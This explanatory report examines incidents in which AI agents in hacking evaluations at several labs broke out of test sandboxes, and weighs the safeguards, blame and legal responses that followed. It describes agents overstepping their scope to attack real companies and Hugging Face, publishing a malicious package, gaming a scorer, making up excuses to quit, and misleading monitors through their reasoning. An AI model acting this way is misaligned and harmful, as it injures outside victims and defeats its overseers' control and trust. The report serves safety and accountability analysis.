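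High-risk workloads can still use a service that supplies cached web pages if they need it. A cache that only hands out stored copies is much safer than one that passes requests on to live websites, which OpenAI will now allow case by case for lower-risk work. On 26 May, agents in a separate experiment exploited a weakness in OpenAI's earlier web cache and used other people's exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

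### Credentials, names and packages

Under Anthropic's rules, the keys for using the model stay outside the test environment. The harness can hold the key and send requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never needs to see it.

This rule would not have stopped Mythos 5. The credentials it used to reach the internet were inside the exercise, and an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for credentials. Those credentials should have worked only within the exercise. Before the run, a tester could try each one to check that it gives no access to the outside. But testers cannot remove credentials that strangers have left in public, such as the 14 for Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents found.

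Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, but a search for exact matches would still miss some cases. Irregular says that in one run, a model went to a site whose name was only somewhat similar to the invented one and came across credentials that someone had posted publicly.

Testers could give their fictional companies web addresses that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. The address then couldn't match a real company's, but the name still could. Opus 4.7 was looking for anything that belonged to the fictional company, so it might have found the real company with the same name whatever address the exercise used.

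Packages need the opposite check from company names, which are dangerous if they exist in the real world. The package name in the Mythos 5 exercise was dangerous because no real package had that name. A script could have looked up every package named in the exercise files and flagged the missing one. Irregular could then have supplied an imitation registry inside the exercise.

### Tasks that the agent can finish

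Anthropic now tells its partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. These checks should reduce the number of agents that get stuck and start looking elsewhere.

In two of Anthropic's incidents, the target stopped working during the run, so a check beforehand would not have been enough. The environment shut down the research model's target, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own. A harness that regularly checked whether the target still responded, and ended the run if it didn't, could have caught both failures.

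Faulty training environments are common even at a company that looks for them. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as misconfiguration, broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

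Testers can be surest that a task is solvable when somebody has already solved it. But if they keep only those tasks, they lose the ones on which a stronger model could show the most progress. Dropping the 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym would probably have removed most of the reason for the agents' message board, but it would also have removed the hardest part of the test.

### Instructions instead of claims

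Under Anthropic's rules, every prompt should now state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Testers should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and the agent has to guess why.

The best evidence that an explicit prohibition could have helped comes from Opus 4.7, which stopped all contact with the real company when an operator's note prohibited access. However, that note came late in the run, and reminders to other models lost much of their effect within a few turns.

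After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products, instead of the simpler instructions used in research, could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the instructions.

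Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a very large test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and such a reduction would have left about seven. One capable agent can be enough for a break-in, although the attack might not have got as far with so few agents sharing discoveries.

A clear scope also doesn't stop every model from doing harm. Anthropic's simulated hacking tests set a clear scope, and Mythos 5 still did severe harm in most of its runs.

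### A working way to give up

An agent that can end its task has less reason to look for another target. When Anthropic gave the research model the option to end the task without penalty if the environment failed, the model did so in every resample within four turns of finding its target gone.

The model was less likely to take the exit later in the run. About 100 actions after the target disappeared, it was trying to work out whether the internet was real. From that point, it took the exit within ten turns in 40% of resamples. An agent may be harder to stop once it has found something else to try.

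The conditions on the exit also limit how many incidents it could have prevented. Opus 4.7's target was still running, and Mythos 5 had a plan it expected to work, so neither had an obvious environment failure to report. An exit that also covered long periods without progress might have helped in Opus 4.7's case, but Anthropic did not report testing one.

The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, so it probably would have stopped if the command for giving up had worked. A tester could have found that fault by trying the command once before the run. At OpenAI, the agent that started the July message board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it might have quit if it had had a way to. That is a guess, because OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

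An easy exit could make test scores less accurate if models abandon hard tasks that they could have solved. In about 19% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged when it looked for biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, the model made up an excuse to give up. Requiring a valid reason for exiting should help. Testers could also offer the exit on tasks they know are solvable and count how often the model takes it.

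### Watching runs and stopping them

Anthropic has built a monitor that checks actions before the harness carries them out. If the agent seems to be trying to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Including the scope should help with a problem Irregular described, where ordinary monitors flag almost everything in a hacking test.

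OpenAI's system depends more on people. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the responders to an alert let ExploitGym continue.

Whether that is fast enough depends on the attack. Each of Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so Opus 4.7's 2,074 actions took an average of 17 to 59 seconds each. At that pace, it went from finding the real company's site to downloading every user's email address in at most 15 to 50 minutes. If staff had spent half an hour investigating an alert, they could easily have acted too late. Mythos 5 spent more than 1,300 actions preparing to publish its package, which would have taken at least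 seven hours at its average pace, so staff would have had plenty of time to intervene.

Anthropic also tried several existing safeguards on the records of the three incidents it studied most closely. The hacking filters from its released models would have blocked all three. The automatic reviewer in its coding agent would have stopped Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but probably not the research model. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have caught Opus 4.7 and the research model but missed Mythos 5, because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Because this monitor runs after the fact, it can only limit the damage. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors catch these attacks reliably, but it built them after it knew what the attacks looked like.

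OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### Which safeguard fits which incident

The table marks a result as "tested" if a developer ran an experiment or tried the safeguard on a recorded run. "Judgement" means the developer believes the safeguard would have helped. "Inferred" means the conclusion follows only from how the incident unfolded.

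| Safeguard | Incidents it would probably have interrupted |
|---|---|
| No egress by any route, verified before the run | All four Claude incidents (judgement); the other Irregular cases, AISI and Hugging Face (inferred) |
| Credentials that work only inside the exercise | Mythos 5 at Irregular (inferred) |
| Checks on company and package names | Opus 4.7, OpenAI's model at Irregular and Mythos 5 at Irregular (all inferred) |
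| A solvable task, with checks on the target during the run | The research model and early Opus 4.6 (inferred); part of the Hugging Face attack (inferred) |
| Scope stated as an instruction | Opus 4.7 (tested with a late note); Mythos 5 at Irregular and the research model (judgement) |
| A working way to give up | The research model (tested); early Opus 4.6 (inferred) |
| Live monitoring that can block actions or end the run | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 at Irregular and the research model (tested); Hugging Face (judgement); AISI (inferred) |

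Only the first safeguard covers every incident, but it is the hardest to guarantee when agents can find unknown flaws in software, as they did at OpenAI.

### The new rules compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have all tightened network access and expanded monitoring. Anthropic's rules mainly address mistakes in setting up a test, especially when another organisation builds it. OpenAI's plan, which focuses on its own infrastructure, requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, isolates or replaces shared services, and adds decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to search regularly for weaknesses. AISI staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and they design tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

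OpenAI found that impossible tasks were a major reason for its agents' behaviour, but its plan of action doesn't include checking that test tasks can be solved. Neither that plan nor Anthropic's rules for partners requires that agents have a way to give up. Anthropic published its exit experiment nine days after the rules, so it may add this requirement later.

The three organisations also restarted at different speeds. Anthropic had resumed external hacking tests by the end of August. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had made the changes it promised, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its testing could resume. OpenAI is bringing back each workload separately, under restrictions.

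Three United States government bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have since recommended verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. This is one of ten voluntary practices in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). OpenAI's experience in July supports this advice, because its agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart.

Some people in the industry doubt that better sandboxes will be enough. Sabin (2026) reported in *Forget the sandbox* that security companies were looking for other ways to control agents without making them less useful. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

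### Do the changes work?

None of the three organisations appears to have published incident rates from before and after its changes. A few months without a break-in would not show that the changes worked, because break-ins were already rare. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about 1 in 23,500 runs, a developer would need roughly 70,000 runs without a break-in to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen.

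The most useful later evidence comes from AISI's Zero Energy range, where a misconfigured router affected only the simulation because AISI had cut off internet access. The same kind of error in July's range could have been much worse.

Anthropic found some similar evidence when it searched recent internal tests run in its own sandboxes. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of an outside system, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Most of these tests predate the new rules, so the results show that isolation can contain ordinary mistakes, but not that the rules have improved it.

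Outsiders know least about Irregular's changes. Woodward told The Record that Irregular's post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the improvements and included no criteria for checking them independently. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular has promised a white paper on safer testing but has not given a publication date.

### The cost of a sealed test

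A sealed test can underestimate what a model could do in a real attack, because an agent without internet access can't look things up, download tools or rent servers as human attackers do. A developer that underestimates a model may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

But the loss may be fairly small for the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs without internet access, and agents on that range built or repaired tools they needed. Success in a sealed test is good evidence that a model has the ability. Failures are harder to interpret, so testers could start with sealed tests and consider allowing internet access only where a failure would affect an important decision.

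Test designers could choose something between a sealed test and an open internet connection, such as stored copies of web pages or an imitation internet. However, a convincing imitation would give agents more reason to mistake the real internet for a fake.

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in late August that AI developers and security companies were reconsidering how they test advanced models. For tests that need an internet connection, Anthropic now works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. This condition is sensible, but the speed of Opus 4.7's attack suggests it will be hard to meet unless the monitor can block an action before it happens.

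Switching on all the safeguards from released models would defeat the purpose of the test. Anthropic found that the instructions alone would have triggered its hacking filters in each of the three runs, before the agent had done anything wrong.

A monitor configured with the exercise's scope avoids much of this conflict, because it can allow attacks on the intended target and block all others. Clear instructions, checked names and a working exit also interfere little with a capability test, which is meant to measure how well an agent can attack the systems in the exercise.

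## Who or what was at fault?

In July 2026, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on how the tests were set up. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, meaning they had behaved in ways their developer did not want. OpenAI and AISI have put more weight on unusual test conditions, while California blames OpenAI. These views conflict less than they seem to, because some are about what caused the harm and others are about who should be held responsible for it.

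### The argument from containment

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, blames the sandbox. An AI agent uses the same techniques as a human intruder, McKerchar argues, so the same controls stop both. Permission to attack one target also doesn't keep an agent from reaching others. McKerchar therefore advises companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have verified that their containment prevents it. This advice works equally well whether a model misreads the evidence that a target is real or ignores it.

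Anthropic reached a similar conclusion on 30 July, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had reached the internet through an open path, without breaking out of its environment, and the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for Claude to believe it was in a simulation, given the false briefing.

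Some facts in the same account did not fit this verdict well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped because of this. Mythos 5 dismissed its doubts about publishing the package partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

### Anthropic changes its verdict

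By September, Anthropic's experiments had pointed to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic said it had earlier relied on Claude's own account because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It still considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but said the error had exposed a second failure, in the models. The open connection let Mythos 5 reach PyPI, but nobody told it to publish malicious code there. Safety training is supposed to work even when other protections fail.

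Anthropic also faulted its own checks. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

Even if the models were misaligned, Anthropic bears some of the blame because it decided how to train Mythos 5. It now thinks it was wrong to leave out the tasks that taught models to stop at legitimate obstacles. The July and September verdicts differ mainly over what Anthropic has to fix. Better sandboxes would be enough if the July verdict were right, but if the September verdict is right, Anthropic would have to change its training and testing even with every sandbox closed.

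### A major warning, or good publicity?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drew a more alarming conclusion. Speaking personally, Cotra called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people would get. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any single run. Cotra thought another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and expected them to be capable of it within about six months.

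The agents may have been trying only to get a good score. They put their effort into fooling an automated scorer, and Cotra accepts that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people. But some of the methods they worked on would also have altered the records that human investigators read. Anthropic also called the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots". It thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults it found, but it considers making far more powerful models reliably safe an unsolved problem.

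Some industry analysts were suspicious of the disclosures. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* said it was hard not to see the July post as partly marketing, since Anthropic had noted that its latest model behaved best. That was a fair criticism of the post's most flattering claim, which later tests undermined by showing that the model rarely stopped. The suspicion fits the September assessment less well, because a company seeking good publicity had little reason to publish such poor results for Mythos 5.

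### Does a false briefing excuse the model?

Suppose the bakery's owner hires a human security tester and says the test network is offline. If the tester finds a working internet connection, the owner was wrong, and the tester can no longer rely on that statement to decide whether the next website is real. A false briefing is therefore a much better excuse for the first contact with a stranger's computer than for hours of attacks.

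The comparison with a human tester isn't entirely fair to Claude, because a human could phone the owner and Claude had nobody to ask during the run. Claude's prompts also said that the exercise was a simulation, which was true of everything Irregular had built. Anthropic is partly to blame for an arrangement in which a confused agent could only guess.

Even so, the false statement doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real. It is also irrelevant to the AISI case, where staff had opened the connection on purpose.

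### Would the same thing happen in ordinary use?

OpenAI and AISI can argue that their tests were nothing like normal work. The testers told the agents to attack and switched off the filters, and some tasks were impossible or looked impossible. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models compromised outside systems far less often when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its products. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

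This argument combines two claims, that a model wouldn't attempt an attack and that safeguards would stop it if it did. The evidence for the second is better. Anthropic tested the hacking filters from its released models on three attacks and found they would have stopped all three. The automatic reviewer in its coding agent was less reliable, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar.

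The first claim is weaker, because agents have overstepped their limits in ordinary programming work, as in the PocketOS deletion. "Ordinary use" also includes security testing, since companies hire people to attack their own systems and can use agents for the same job. McKerchar warns that an agent doing this may attack the company's suppliers without permission.

### Removing one cause at a time

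A simple way to test whether something caused an event is to ask whether the event would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. For the Claude incidents, it gives four possibilities:

| | The model attacks a system it finds | The model stops at a stranger's system |
|---|---|---|
| The connection is open | A break-in | No break-in |
| The connection is closed | No break-in, but the fault in the model stays hidden | No break-in |

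The break-in required both the open connection and the decision to attack, so neither can be singled out as the "real" cause. The same applies to the Hugging Face case, with the flaws in OpenAI's package service in place of the open connection.

Some ways of avoiding the break-in would have been better than others. If Irregular's connection had been closed, nobody would have been harmed, but Anthropic might not have discovered how Mythos 5 behaved when it found a way out. A model with that fault could then cause harm elsewhere if another company configured its barrier badly.

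The but-for test also can't show how to divide the blame, because every necessary condition passes it. A weak password on the victim's server may have been as necessary to the attack as the open connection.

### Who had to check, notice and warn?

One way to decide who was careless is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

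cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

At the rate in Anthropic's first review, a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of at least one break-in. If a break-in costs its victim $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, the expected harm is about $4,000 per batch. Trying to open an outside website costs almost nothing, and even a day spent checking the less obvious routes would probably cost less than $4,000. The website check would be worth doing even if a break-in cost far less than $100,000.

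Both Irregular and Anthropic could have made that check. Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic told its models that they were offline. Their contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it made one of them responsible for the check. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to make repairs, but it doesn't settle who was legally responsible. OpenAI had no contractor to share the blame. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states complained that the company had "failed to confirm" that its isolated environment was isolated.

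Anthropic and Irregular were also best placed to notice the break-ins, because they had the transcripts and the network logs. The victims had only their own logs and no way to know that an AI test was under way. Some victims had made the attacks easier with weak passwords or exposed credentials, and a court could reduce their damages for carelessness, but weak security did not give anyone permission to break in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that outsiders shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. McKerchar advises them to improve their defences anyway, which is good advice whoever is to blame.

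California's data-breach law requires a company to tell residents when an intruder has taken certain personal information from it. Because this duty falls on the victim, people may not be warned if the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed, so their customers could learn of it only if Anthropic told the organisations first. Anthropic did so three days after identifying the incidents.

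### California's suit and the federal inquiry

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*).

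The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, lawmakers deliberately wrote it broadly enough to reach new kinds of misconduct. The law suits a case about AI agents because the state can focus on OpenAI's practices and public promises about safety without showing that anyone at the company wanted the attack.

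The state combines the containment and misalignment explanations. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, evidence of misalignment makes OpenAI's position worse, because a company that knows its models deceive and disobey has more reason to contain them.

Some of these allegations may not hold up. California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led to the discovery. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that number doesn't show how many cases affected outsiders.

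OpenAI told Boone that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar incidents, so the complaint about selective enforcement has some merit. The argument is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's conduct, because a danger known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. OpenAI's incident also involved about 700 agents and followed two months of warnings.

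The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a public-interest law group sued the company in September. The group's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

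The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from both. Axios later reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its authority to police unfair or deceptive practices, so the companies' public statements about safety may matter as much as the break-ins.

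### Access that no person intended

Computer-misuse law fits these incidents poorly because it depends on what a person intended. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Anthropic's staff intended Claude to break into a fictional company, and nobody has shown that they meant it to enter a real one.

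The agent's own purpose can't supply the necessary intent, since an AI system is not a legal person that a court can convict. Prosecutors would have to show that an employee or the company itself had that intent. That would be easier if staff had known that agents were attacking outsiders and had let them continue. The OpenAI responders who let ExploitGym carry on in June knew that agents were moving through the company's own network, but that is different from knowing of attacks on outsiders.

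Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the Hugging Face attack would probably have been a crime under the American statute if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. The damage to Hugging Face could have been the same in either case.

Victims can still sue for negligence, which requires carelessness but not intent. They would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their losses. Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to autonomous agents.

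### What companies must report

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. KQED reported that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

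The exclusion may be narrower than that. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception is only for evaluations designed to bring out such deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show the greater risk, which is hard when the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer. Even if a report were required, it would go to the state rather than to the public or the victims.

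New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A shorter deadline won't help if an incident falls outside the definition, or if the developer takes months to discover it, as Anthropic did.

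### Who investigates the companies?

OpenAI cites independent reports as evidence of its openness, but California alleges that the company has obstructed the state's investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Both sides could be partly right, since METR and Redwood Research published a great deal about one week of agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set the scope of their report. It left out the May warnings and the quality of OpenAI's response, which are central to any claim that the company was careless.

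Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's. In July, Anthropic also planned to let METR run the relevant models, which METR couldn't do with OpenAI's main model. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but both sides must agree to extend the investigation beyond the first eight weeks.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was critical even though Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, so a company's approval doesn't rule out criticism. But outsiders see only the reports that a company doesn't veto. An investigator that depends on a company's cooperation may also worry about losing access in future, even if nobody threatens it.

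Subpoenas reduce this dependence, but they give a company that expects a lawsuit a reason to disclose as little as possible. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, partly avoids this problem because it can compel evidence and the law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. The United States has no equivalent body for AI incidents, so at present they are mostly left to investigators the company has let in or to prosecutors, whom it has reason to resist.
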